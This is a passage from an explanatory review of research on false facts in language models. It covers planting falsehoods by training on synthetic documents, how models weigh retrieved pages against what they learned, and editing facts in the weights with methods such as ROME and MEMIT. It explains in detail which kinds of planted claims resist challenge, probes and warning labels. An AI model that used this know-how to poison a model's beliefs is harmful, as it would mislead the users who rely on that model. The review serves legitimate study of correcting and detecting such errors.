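Prompting and document training gave very different results when the researchers challenged the planted falsehoods. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, but the planted version said it had passed by 52 per cent to 48. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model then correctly answered that the amendment had failed, while the document-trained model repeated the false result and attributed it to "verified information".

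The researchers also asked models to find the errors in a passage containing the false claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the document-trained models usually kept to it and defended it with details from the invented account, except when it was blatantly false.

When challenged, models tended to abandon false claims supplied in a prompt but kept most of those trained into their weights. A prompt leaves the correct fact in the weights, so the model can still use it when challenged. Document training probably leaves much less of the correct fact to return to.

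To test whether the document-trained models were only pretending to believe the false facts, Slocum and colleagues compared them with an unmodified model told to pretend that the facts were true. The unmodified model gave the false answers to ordinary questions, but much less often when told to scrutinise its reasoning or when a wrong answer would have caused harm. On subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the document-trained models kept giving the false answer even when it would have caused harm.

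Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model hold claims from its prompt as firmly as claims learned in training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts, stating the relevant fact in the prompt for each document, and then gave it new false facts in the same way. After training on 10,000 facts, the model treated the new ones as its own knowledge in 86 per cent of simple questions, up from 9 per cent before. When challenged, it still abandoned prompted claims more often than other copies of the model abandoned claims they had learned from documents.

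Their scoring counts an answer as a failure if the model mentions that the fact came from its prompt, which the original model nearly always did. That mention would greatly help someone using a chatbot, because it shows where to look for the error.

Slocum and colleagues also tried giving a document-trained model more time to think. They used Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and tested six facts that did not concern events after the cutoff. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, for increasingly rigorous analysis, or for as much thinking as a person might do in up to a full working day, and in some runs they forced the reasoning to an exact length. They always told the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. None of these methods consistently reduced the false answers. The model switched between the true and false versions while reasoning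 in at most 10 per cent of cases, and on plausible claims it mostly switched to the false one. In the cake example, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model had begun to repeat itself. Newer models can reason productively for far longer, and developers may train future ones to check whether what they learned is true. But longer reasoning can't supply missing evidence, so a model whose training data mentioned Eldmere only in the travel blog has nothing to check 1748 against.

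### When the model meets contrary evidence

Citing real-world facts that conflicted with the planted claim did little to correct the document-trained models. They usually gave vague answers that accepted both the facts and the claim, often calling for a "nuanced understanding".

A web page worked much better. When the researchers had a simulated search tool return a full account of the true version, false answers fell substantially. But when they gave an unmodified model a search result that supported the false version, it often adopted the falsehood. The two effects were about equally strong for most kinds of fact, so the true page probably worked because models generally accept detailed search results, whether true or false.

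A good page can therefore correct a falsehood learned in training, but only in answers written with that page in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that, of all the forms of evidence they tried, a system prompt had the weakest effect and a search result had the strongest. A false web page might well hold up better under challenge than a false system prompt did, so the comparison between prompting and training is limited evidence about retrieved falsehoods.

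### What shows inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes while reading them. A probe trained on general-knowledge questions mostly classified the planted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. This happened after both prompting and document training, but again not for the most blatant claims.

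To make the test harder to pass, they then planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, included 20 subjects about which they had planted nothing, and trained probes specifically to pick out the planted falsehoods. The probes identified most of these falsehoods. Those they missed were claims about events, planted by training on documents, and included all of those set after the cutoff and three of the five set before it.

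A probe may detect a planted claim even if the model doesn't treat the claim as false. For example, the generated documents used words of surprise more often than normal web text, and the probe may have detected that difference. An inspector with access to the weights might still use such a probe to look for planted falsehoods, but it would be least reliable on plausible claims about events, which make up much of what people would want corrected.

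Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, which measures how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in a model's middle layers. These words appeared much more strongly when the original model processed a prompt containing a false fact than when the prompt contained none. They did not appear in the same way when a document-trained model processed its own planted claim. This fits the idea that a prompt suppresses the correct knowledge without replacing it, although the general-knowledge probe did not detect this difference.

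### Why blatant falsehoods hold less well

After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it correctly marked the law as false when asked to find the mistakes in a passage that stated it. Slocum and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency mainly with blatantly false claims.

A model has been trained on much more text that contradicts a blatant falsehood than text that contradicts a less obvious one. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each false answer before any planting. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how well a claim took hold. Far more facts also depend on the law of gravity than on whether Indonesia withdrew an application. The false gravity law conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits, tides and textbook exercises,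 and any of these could lead it back to the right law.

Blatant claims also needed more text. Most claims began to take hold at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and the blatant ones continued to strengthen with more. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked for plausible claims, but for one blatant claim, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 cut the rate of false answers from 80 to 50 per cent, with the amount of training held constant. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, planted claims held equally well or better as size increased.

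Warning labels also made a difference only for blatant claims. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and one version also listed the false parts. The notices had little or no effect on plausible claims, even though the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked. Making the people and institutions in the documents more or less credible also had little effect. A developer who finds the Eldmere blog in its training text should remove it, because labelling it as wrong may not be enough.

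By these standards, 1748 is close to an ideal falsehood, because it is as believable as 1784 and the model has learned almost nothing else about Eldmere that would conflict with it.

The results for events after the training cutoff somewhat overstate the effect of planting falsehoods. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events didn't happen. The original model often treated the false version as more likely even before the planting, so some of its later agreement was already there.

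### Repeating a claim and acting on it

A model may give a planted answer without using it much in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight open models on up to 1,000 short statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the models favoured the false one in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. In a guessing game, a simple program then asked the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities, and used the answers to choose one of eight cards. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

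That seems to conflict with the results for the oven software and the finance degree. The difference may be that a false capital of France is an obvious falsehood, or that the training text consisted of short, templated statements. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much better at using the claim in answers to indirect ones.

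A model can also give the true answer when asked directly but act on the falsehood, which matters more for corrections. After a lower dose of falsehoods, one small model switched its choice from the true capital to the false one in 63 games. In 26 of them, it still preferred the true capital as its direct answer. Tian and Rizoiu also report that later training on true statements restored the facts but not the decisions based on them, so someone who checked only the direct answer would conclude that the correction had worked.

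They found something similar with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained copies of a model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, and asked each for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

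After training on the false posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were responses to prompts that had not mentioned arson. The numbers are small and varied a lot between training runs. Models often repeated the story about arrests without the figure of 183, so a check that searched answers for the false number would have missed most of the errors.

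### How closely this resembles ordinary training

*Believe It or Not* used about 20 million tokens of documents per claim, and these made up roughly half of a short final stage of training. Alber and colleagues' estimate for Llama 2 was also 20 million tokens, but spread among 2 trillion. A model probably learns a claim more easily when half of its latest training text repeats it. Zhang and colleagues planted their claims during pretraining, but their training run was only about 5 per cent as long as the full run of the models they were copying, and they used far more false text than would exist for an obscure error. None of these experiments shows that a model would learn 1748 from half a dozen pages.

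The planted documents also agreed with each other. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency and clear restatement of the claim mattered much more than realism. Many web articles about a famous hoax dispute it, so the experiments probably exaggerate how firmly a model would hold to a widely debunked claim. They are a better guide to errors that nobody has disputed.

Training on one claim also has side effects. When asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, models often named the planted one, though a falsehood learned in pretraining would not normally come to light this way. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that beliefs planted this way may be role-play or may depend on context. The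 pretending test is evidence against role-play for most of the plausible claims, but the model that used a false law of gravity and then rejected it seems to have believed it only in some contexts.

A falsehood that survives debates and instructions may not survive retraining, which changes the model's weights. If 40,000 documents can teach a model that Eldmere dates from 1748, a similar set could presumably teach it that the date is 1784. Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city game is a reason to test such a correction on more than the founding date.

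## Experiments where retrieved text conflicts with what a model learned

Suppose a model has learned the correct founding year for Eldmere, 1784, and a search returns the travel blog with 1748. Another model has learned 1748, and a search returns a page from the town archive with the correct year. The first model should keep the year it learned and the second should adopt the retrieved one, but both have much the same evidence, a page that disagrees with what they learned.

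Researchers have to test models both on retrieved pages that correct a falsehood learned in training and on pages that contradict something true the model learned. A model that always followed the page would do perfectly in the first case and badly in the second, while one that always kept to its training would do the opposite. If researchers tested only one case, they could mistake either habit for good judgement.

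### Wrong pages and right pages

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had GPT-4o write over 1,200 questions from web pages in six domains: drug doses, Olympic records, news, years, names and places. Six models answered each question from memory and then again with the page in the prompt, either intact or with the answer changed. To change the answers, the researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with others that ranged from similar to comical.

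| Model | Followed a wrong page when its own answer was right | Followed a right page when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

In the right-hand column, the models kept their own wrong answer in only 4 to 7 per cent of cases and otherwise followed the right page or gave a third answer, which is encouraging for correcting models through search. But many of the wrong answers were probably guesses. Without a page, GPT-4o got 9 per cent of the news questions right, and a model that guesses a basketball score has not firmly learned a false one. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues trained into models are a closer match for 1748, and a true search result substantially reduced the false answers there too.

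Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct pages equally often, but GPT-4o accepted incorrect pages about twice as often as Claude Opus did. So a model can resist more false pages without rejecting more of the true ones.

One clue is how far the page's value lies from the model's own. Wu and colleagues found that models followed a page less often as this distance grew. Asked when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee in the US House of Representatives, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory (the right year is 1976). It switched to 1965 when the page gave that year, but kept 1975 when the page gave 1899 or 2053. It accepted "Sandra Gumulya" as the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya". Models therefore mostly catch errors that a careful reader would also catch, and a careful reader wouldn't catch 1748.

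A model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to the words of its own answer, had a weaker effect. For every 10-point rise in that probability, models followed the page about 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. The researchers also tried comparing the model's confidence in its answers with and without the page, and using the answer that ranked higher. For GPT-4o, this cut errors from following wrong pages by about two-thirds but quadrupled errors from ignoring right pages, though from a low level.

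A real search usually returns several pages. With four related documents added to the prompt, GPT-4o followed the wrong page 38 per cent of the time, down from 58, and still followed the right page 87 per cent of the time. Claude Opus followed wrong pages only slightly less often, while the rate at which it followed right pages fell from 90 per cent to 78.

### Newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models, most of which now have successors: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 450 questions were mainly about films, books and other creative works, and each came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. When this sentence simply came before the question, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini repeated the false answer about 98 to 99 per cent of the time.

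These three models could answer only 46 to 62 per cent of the questions on their own, so in many of those cases they had no right answer to abandon. But even on the questions they had got right, the three followed the false sentence 93 to 98 per cent of the time in a version that first reminded each model of its own answer. Llama did so 57 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 78 per cent.

Most of these rates are well above those from 2024, but the tests differ too much to show that models have become more likely to accept false text. Wu and colleagues included absurd values, which models tend to reject. Models may also take a bare sentence placed before a question as something the user wants them to assume. Still, the results give no sign that the problem had gone away by 2026.

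Every sentence in the newer test was false, so the test gives only indirect evidence of how models respond to true pages. When the three commercial models' own answers were wrong, they switched to a different wrong answer 95 to 98 per cent of the time. They would probably have accepted a true sentence as readily.

Models switched to the false answer less often when they had answered the question earlier in the conversation and were then shown the false sentence as a "new source". GPT-5.5 switched 95 per cent of the time on obscure subjects and 71 per cent on famous ones, and Claude's figures were almost the same. Gemini switched about 95 per cent of the time on both. A correction may therefore work better if the page containing it is in the prompt before the model first answers.

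A subject's popularity, measured by its Wikipedia page views, may not always be the best predictor of whether a document will change a model's answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least likely to change answers about facts that change over time or are disputed, and that this distinction predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but for stable facts, such as who directed a film. If both results hold, retrieved pages will be least likely to change a model's answers about changing and disputed facts, where people most need search.

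Instructions made the largest difference. When Jeripity Venkata told the models that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the false sentence only 6 to 12 per cent of the time, though Llama still followed it 51 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 71 per cent. The instruction would be a good defence against the travel blog, but it would presumably also lead a model that had learned 1748 to reject the town archive.

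### What makes a false text convincing

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, compared kinds of false text. Their benchmark, MisBench, contains about 10.3 million texts written by Llama 3 70B, 24 for each of 431,113 questions. For each question, 18 of the texts are false. Some contradict a fact outright, some present a false update dated in the future, and some confuse two things that share a name. Each kind comes in six styles: Wikipedia entry, news report, scientific reference, blog, technical language and confident language.

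The researchers picked questions a model could answer correctly without help and then added one false text. Less than 20 per cent of the time, each model kept to what it had learned. When the researchers also supplied a true text, models generally preferred it to the false one, and larger models did so more strongly.

Peng and colleagues interpret this as a preference for evidence that agrees with what the model already learned. In their test, the model had learned the truth. But a model that had learned 1748 might prefer the blog to the archive for the same reason when a search returned both.

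On simple questions, false texts in the style of a Wikipedia entry or a scientific reference misled models most. On questions that required combining two facts, texts in the style of news reports and texts in confident language misled them more. A model wrote all the texts, and the experiment tested their style but not the names of real publishers, so the results don't show whether a chatbot would give a newspaper more weight than a blog.

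Models could often recognise the false texts when asked to look for them. GPT-4o labelled 88 to 99 per cent of them as misinformation, depending on the kind of text. That score counts only false texts, though, so a model that called everything misinformation would have scored 100 per cent.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Some of this readiness to follow a supplied text seems to come from instruction tuning, because it trains models to do what users ask. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, compared four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their untuned versions. They took questions that each model could answer and added a persuasive paragraph supporting a wrong answer. One argued that Virginia was the first US state because English settlers founded Jamestown there in 1607. (The first state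 was Delaware.)

When the paragraph came in a separate message from the user, the tuned models adopted the wrong answer more often than the untuned ones, in all four pairs and on all three question sets. The rate rose most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 53 to 92 per cent on one set. The researchers also presented the paragraph as the assistant's own earlier message, and all four untuned models followed it most often there. After tuning, three of the four followed it most often when it came from the user.

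The untuned models had no built-in conversation format, so Han and colleagues had to improvise one, which may account for some of the difference. Their experiment also used text that a user pastes in. A chatbot may receive search results in another form, and developers could train it to trust them less.

The researchers then added a warning that the document might be wrong. On one question set, this cut GPT-4o's rate of adopting falsehoods by 69 per cent relative to its earlier level and GPT-4o mini's by 20 per cent, while the small open models barely changed. As in the 2026 test, the warning helped a strong commercial model most, and the researchers tried it only on false documents.

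### Weighting pages by credibility

A company that runs a model can also reduce the influence of a doubtful page inside it. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, do this through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word counts when the model produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the words in the prompt, and each head's weights add up to 1. Their method, CrAM (credibility-aware attention modification), starts from a credibility score for each page:

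> rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)
>
> new attention = old attention × rescaled score, adjusted so that the weights again add up to 1

Suppose the Eldmere archive scores 10, a local history site 7 and the blog 1. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.67 and 0. If a head had put 0.2 of its attention on the archive, 0.3 on the history site and 0.5 on the blog, multiplying gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which becomes 0.5, 0.5 and 0 after the adjustment. (This ignores the words of the question, which keep a score of 1.)

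Deng and colleagues change only some of the attention heads. They choose these by reducing the false document's weight in one head at a time, over 100 sample questions, and measuring how much less probable the false answer becomes. Changing every head gave worse results.

On a set of trivia questions, Llama 3 8B answered 64.3 per cent correctly with four relevant Wikipedia passages. Adding a single false text cut this to 36.8 per cent, even though the genuine passages outnumbered it. CrAM restored accuracy to 64.4 per cent when the researchers set the scores themselves, giving 10 to every Wikipedia passage and 1 to every false text.

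Nobody has perfect scores in practice, so the researchers also had GPT-3.5 score the documents. With those scores, CrAM reached 62.2 per cent accuracy, against 57.7 per cent for leaving out the low-scored documents. Across three models and two question sets, CrAM's advantage was only 1.4 to 4.5 points, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from having good scores.

A person or another model therefore has to decide that the archive deserves a 10 and the blog a 1. A scoring model that had learned 1748 might give the archive a lower score. The formula also gives the lowest-scored page a zero even when every page is reliable, so scores of 8, 9 and 10 become 0, 0.5 and 1.

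### When the claim and its correction are both in the prompt

A debunking article repeats the claim it debunks, and a chatbot may also retrieve the article that made the claim. In a related experiment, described in *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles from conflicting sources. Six of the regular sources gave a false version of a fact and two gave the right one. The next round's sources included the models' own articles in some runs and additional outside material in others.

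By the fifth round, the complete false claim appeared 7.3 percentage points more often in the runs with returning articles, but explicit endorsements of it were 8.3 points less common. An article can report a false claim as something others believe, or as an open dispute, and still pass every detail on to the next writer, so counting only endorsements would make the error appear to be fading.

Liu then removed false details from the earlier articles but left the outside sources unchanged. The models reproduced the errors about as often as before. Rewriting one page about Eldmere would probably achieve little while the same search still returned half a dozen copies.

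A chatbot may also fetch a copy of a retracted paper that lacks the retraction notice. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. When asked whether journals had retracted them, the models wrongly said no in 82 to 88 per cent of cases. They made the opposite mistake only 28 times among 34,070 sound papers. The results show that the notice needs to be in the text the chatbot fetches, but because the study tested only memory, they don't show how models respond to a notice they can see.

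A user can also withdraw a claim after the model has relied on it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this on ten open models with logic and selection puzzles. In the simplest, the user lists three candidates' scores, adds that candidate B has priority, and asks whom to choose. The user then withdraws the priority claim. The model should now change its answer from B unless B also has the highest score.

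The models were right 93.1 per cent of the time when withdrawing a claim should have changed the answer, so the claim had mostly lost its influence. They were right only 46.7 per cent of the time when the answer should have stayed the same, because they often dropped a sound conclusion along with the bad reason for it. Writing out brief reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5 per cent. On a harder set of logic problems, the models correctly changed their answer in just 42.3 per cent of cases, but they had initially solved only 52.7 per cent of those problems.

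These puzzles are very different from news, but a chatbot could easily make the same mistake with Eldmere. If the blog and the archive both mention a weekly market and the user tells the chatbot to disregard the blog, it may leave out the market too.

Models are less likely to give up their own mistakes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that they sometimes retract wrong answers but usually do not, even when they have the knowledge needed to recognize the error. It did not cover reasoning models, which often change their answers while working through a problem.

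Contradicting a model may not be enough to correct it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated colleagues. The models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their right answers when the colleagues were divided, and 62.9 per cent when the colleagues were unanimously wrong. They corrected 32.7 per cent of their wrong answers when the colleagues were divided, and only 51.5 per cent when the colleagues were unanimously right.

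Correct pages had persuaded models more often than incorrect ones. The colleagues gave answers without reasons, whereas a page usually supplies some supporting detail, and Qu et al. suggest that this may be why the colleagues' correct answers helped so little. They also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder. Even so, someone correcting a chatbot would do well to supply the archive page as well as saying that the answer is wrong.

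### Search as a patch for what a model learned

Removing the blog from a search index ends its effect on new answers from that index once any stored copies are gone, regardless of how readily the model accepts retrieved text. A conversation that has already fetched the page still has it in the prompt. After the removal, new answers depend on the model's weights. A model that learned 1784 can go back to it, while a model that learned 1748 will continue to give 1748, perhaps now without a link that would help anyone trace the mistake.

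Putting the town archive online is less certain to help. It corrects the wrong date learned in training, 1748, only if the chatbot runs a search, the search finds the archive and the model follows it. Suppose the chatbot searches for 80 per cent of questions involving Eldmere's age and finds the archive in 70 per cent of those searches. If it then follows the archive 90 per cent of the time, about the best rate in the 2024 test, the archive determines the answer in about half of all cases (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504). The first two figures are invented, but a low rate at any step would limit how often the archive corrects the answer.

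Indirect questions are likely to be a weak point. A request for a timeline of the county's towns may trigger a search about the county, or no search at all, and the model then fills in Eldmere's date from its weights. A company could attach the archive page to every question that names the town. The model would then not have to search for the page or find it, but this would work only for errors that somebody has reported and questions that match the company's rule. A programmer who uses the same model without the company's search system would still get 1748.

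The blog also needs correcting. If a search returns both pages, a model that learned 1748 in training may favour the blog because it agrees with what the model learned. The archive page doesn't change the model's weights, so it can correct the answer only while search keeps finding it. If the town lets its website lapse, the model can go back to giving 1748.

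## Experiments on editing a false fact in the weights

To correct the year that a model gives without search, the developer has to change the weights. Knowledge editing is meant to do this in seconds, without retraining, by changing a small part of the weights. In the most common approach, locate-then-edit, researchers find which part of the model supplies the fact and then rewrite it.

### Finding where a model looks up a fact

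A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier words, then a feed-forward network processes each word or piece of a word separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the feed-forward network as a store of keys and values. Its first half turns a name such as "Eldmere" into a list of numbers, the key. Its second half multiplies the key by a grid of weights, W, to produce another list of numbers, the value, which carries what the model has learned about Eldmere. Every name uses the same grid, so a change made for Eldmere can also alter the values for other towns.

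Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit by causal tracing, which compares three kinds of run on the same sentence. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record its internal numbers. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore the recorded numbers at one layer and one word, then measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. They repeat the third run for every layer and word.

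They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last piece of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points, and most of that effect came from the feed-forward networks. However, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the places found by tracing are not always the best ones to edit.

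### Rewriting one entry

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), needs a key, k, and a new value, v. The key for Eldmere is the average of the keys that the model computes for 50 short random texts ending in "Eldmere". To find the value, ROME searches for numbers that make the model continue "Eldmere was founded in" with 1784. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Eldmere is a", so that the model still describes Eldmere as a town.

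ROME then changes the grid so that k produces exactly v:

> new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

The term v − Wk is the difference between the desired value and the current one. C measures how strongly each part of the key is used in ordinary text (a sample of Wikipedia), and its inverse, C⁻¹, shifts the change towards the less-used parts. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Eldmere's key is (2, 1) and W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it leaves every key unchanged. The current value is then (2, 1), which makes the model answer 1748. The wanted value is (2, 3), which makes it answer 1784. C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, which means ordinary text uses the first number more than the second.

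- The gap is (2, 3) − (2, 1) = (0, 2).
- C⁻¹k is (2 ÷ 4, 1 ÷ 1) = (0.5, 1).
- The divisor is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2.
- The change to W has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 1), so the new W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 2).

The new W turns (2, 1) into (2, 3), as intended. But it also turns a neighbouring town's key, (1, 0), into (1, 0.5), whereas the old W left it unchanged. Without C, the neighbour's output would have moved by 0.8 instead of 0.5.

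In one demonstration, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it gave the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine. Its output then credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Across 7,500 such edits, each made separately, the model ranked the new answer above the old one for almost every direct prompt and for 96.4 per cent of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, it ranked the right answer above the new one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

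ROME edits a fact in one direction only, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A developer who corrected Eldmere's founding year might still get the answer "Eldmere" when asking the model which town received its charter in 1748.

### Editing many facts

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. It spreads each change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT looks for the best compromise among many facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the rule for each layer, where K and V hold all the new keys and values side by side:

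> change to W = (V − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

With the numbers for Eldmere, this rule closes two-thirds of the gap and moves the neighbour by 0.33 instead of 0.5.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) takes a sample of knowledge that the model should keep, finds the directions that the sample's keys do not use, and allows edits only in those directions. If the neighbour's key (1, 0) is in the sample, an edit can only change how W treats the second number. W then becomes (1, 0) and (0, 3), which gives Eldmere the right value and leaves the neighbour's value unchanged. But the value for a town with the key (0, 1) that was not in the sample changes by 2, whereas ROME would have changed it by 1.

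Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested how well this protection works. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer in 99 per cent of direct prompts and 93 per cent of rewordings, much as the original paper reported. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 89 to 69 per cent. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers the sampled keys, and evidently many neighbouring facts fall outside it. Performance remained stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and heavy editing also made models worse at general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests.

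### Four tests of an edit

Researchers usually test an edit in four ways.

| Test | Example | Before the edit | After a good edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the question used for the edit | When was Eldmere founded? | 1748 | 1784 |
| Generalisation: the same question reworded | In what year did Eldmere get its charter? | 1748 | 1784 |
| Portability: something that follows from the fact | When is Eldmere's 250th anniversary? | 1998 | 2034 |
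| Locality: something that should stay the same | When was the neighbouring town founded? | 1760 | 1760 |

Portability matters most to someone who wants the whole error gone, but researchers often don't test it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the original evaluations of 14 editing methods, and only two of those evaluations included portability.

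### Editing the mistakes models really make

Meng and colleagues planted false facts, because a model can't already have learned them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used true facts instead. They took 19,249 questions from three widely used question sets and edited the right answers into each model only for the questions it had got wrong. One question was who the photographer Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola).

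Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96 per cent. When Yang and colleagues tested six methods on Llama 2 7B, making one edit at a time, the average success rate was 38.5 per cent. ROME reached 58.5 per cent and MEMIT 55.2 per cent. FT-M, a restricted form of ordinary fine-tuning, did slightly better at 61.1 per cent.

The new questions were only a little harder than the old ones. Most of the drop came from how researchers had been scoring answers, and success on the older question sets also fell sharply under realistic conditions. Yang and colleagues varied those conditions on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 of their questions. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

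| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model writes the answer without help | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges the answer as right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Earlier tests helped the model considerably. If a model began its answer about Grete Stern with "Juan", the test counted one mistake, replaced "Juan" with the correct "Horacio" and had the model predict the next word. They also gave partial credit and cut off each answer at the length of the correct one.

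That cut-off hid the most errors. Without a fixed cut-off, models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Another repeated the name of the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen several times, which suggests that the edit had worked. So the final row probably understates how often the editing changed the fact, although a user would still see a bad answer.

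### One edit after another

A company that receives corrections over months would have to keep editing the same model. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeated ROME and MEMIT edits increasingly affected other facts and erased earlier edits. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

Yang and colleagues found the same problem when they scored edits realistically. After 1,000 edits in a row, FT-M averaged 40.5 per cent success on the edited questions, and the other methods averaged 9.3 per cent. They also used MEMIT to edit 100 facts in five batches of 20. Success on the first batch started high but fell sharply as they added later batches.

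Ren and colleagues ran a broader comparison on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They let each model write its own answer and had a larger model judge it. Its judgements matched people's in 96 per cent of 250 cases. They also included a simple alternative, selective contextual reasoning (SCR), which does not change the weights. SCR stores each correction as text, looks up the ones relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt.

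This was the share of edited questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after a growing number of edits:

| Method | 10 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | Full question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 73% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 74% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 80% | 74% | 69% |
| SCR | 97% | 91% | 85% | 84% |

MEMIT still worked after 500 edits but had failed completely by 1,000, so a company using it could have little warning before it failed. AlphaEdit kept working, but only with suitable settings and models. Changing one setting lowered its final score on a similar run from 67 to 37 per cent, and it scored almost zero on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after repeated edits.

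In nearly all the comparisons, SCR had a higher average score over the four tests than every method that edits weights, but it did not score highest on every test. When Ren and colleagues made single edits to Qwen3-14B, the model answered 68 per cent of the edited questions correctly with ROME and 49 per cent with SCR.

SCR's task was also easier than searching the web, because its store held only the corrections, with no unreliable pages that might contradict them. The comparison is therefore good evidence for attaching a trusted page to a question, but weaker evidence for relying on an open search to find one.

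### Consequences and neighbours

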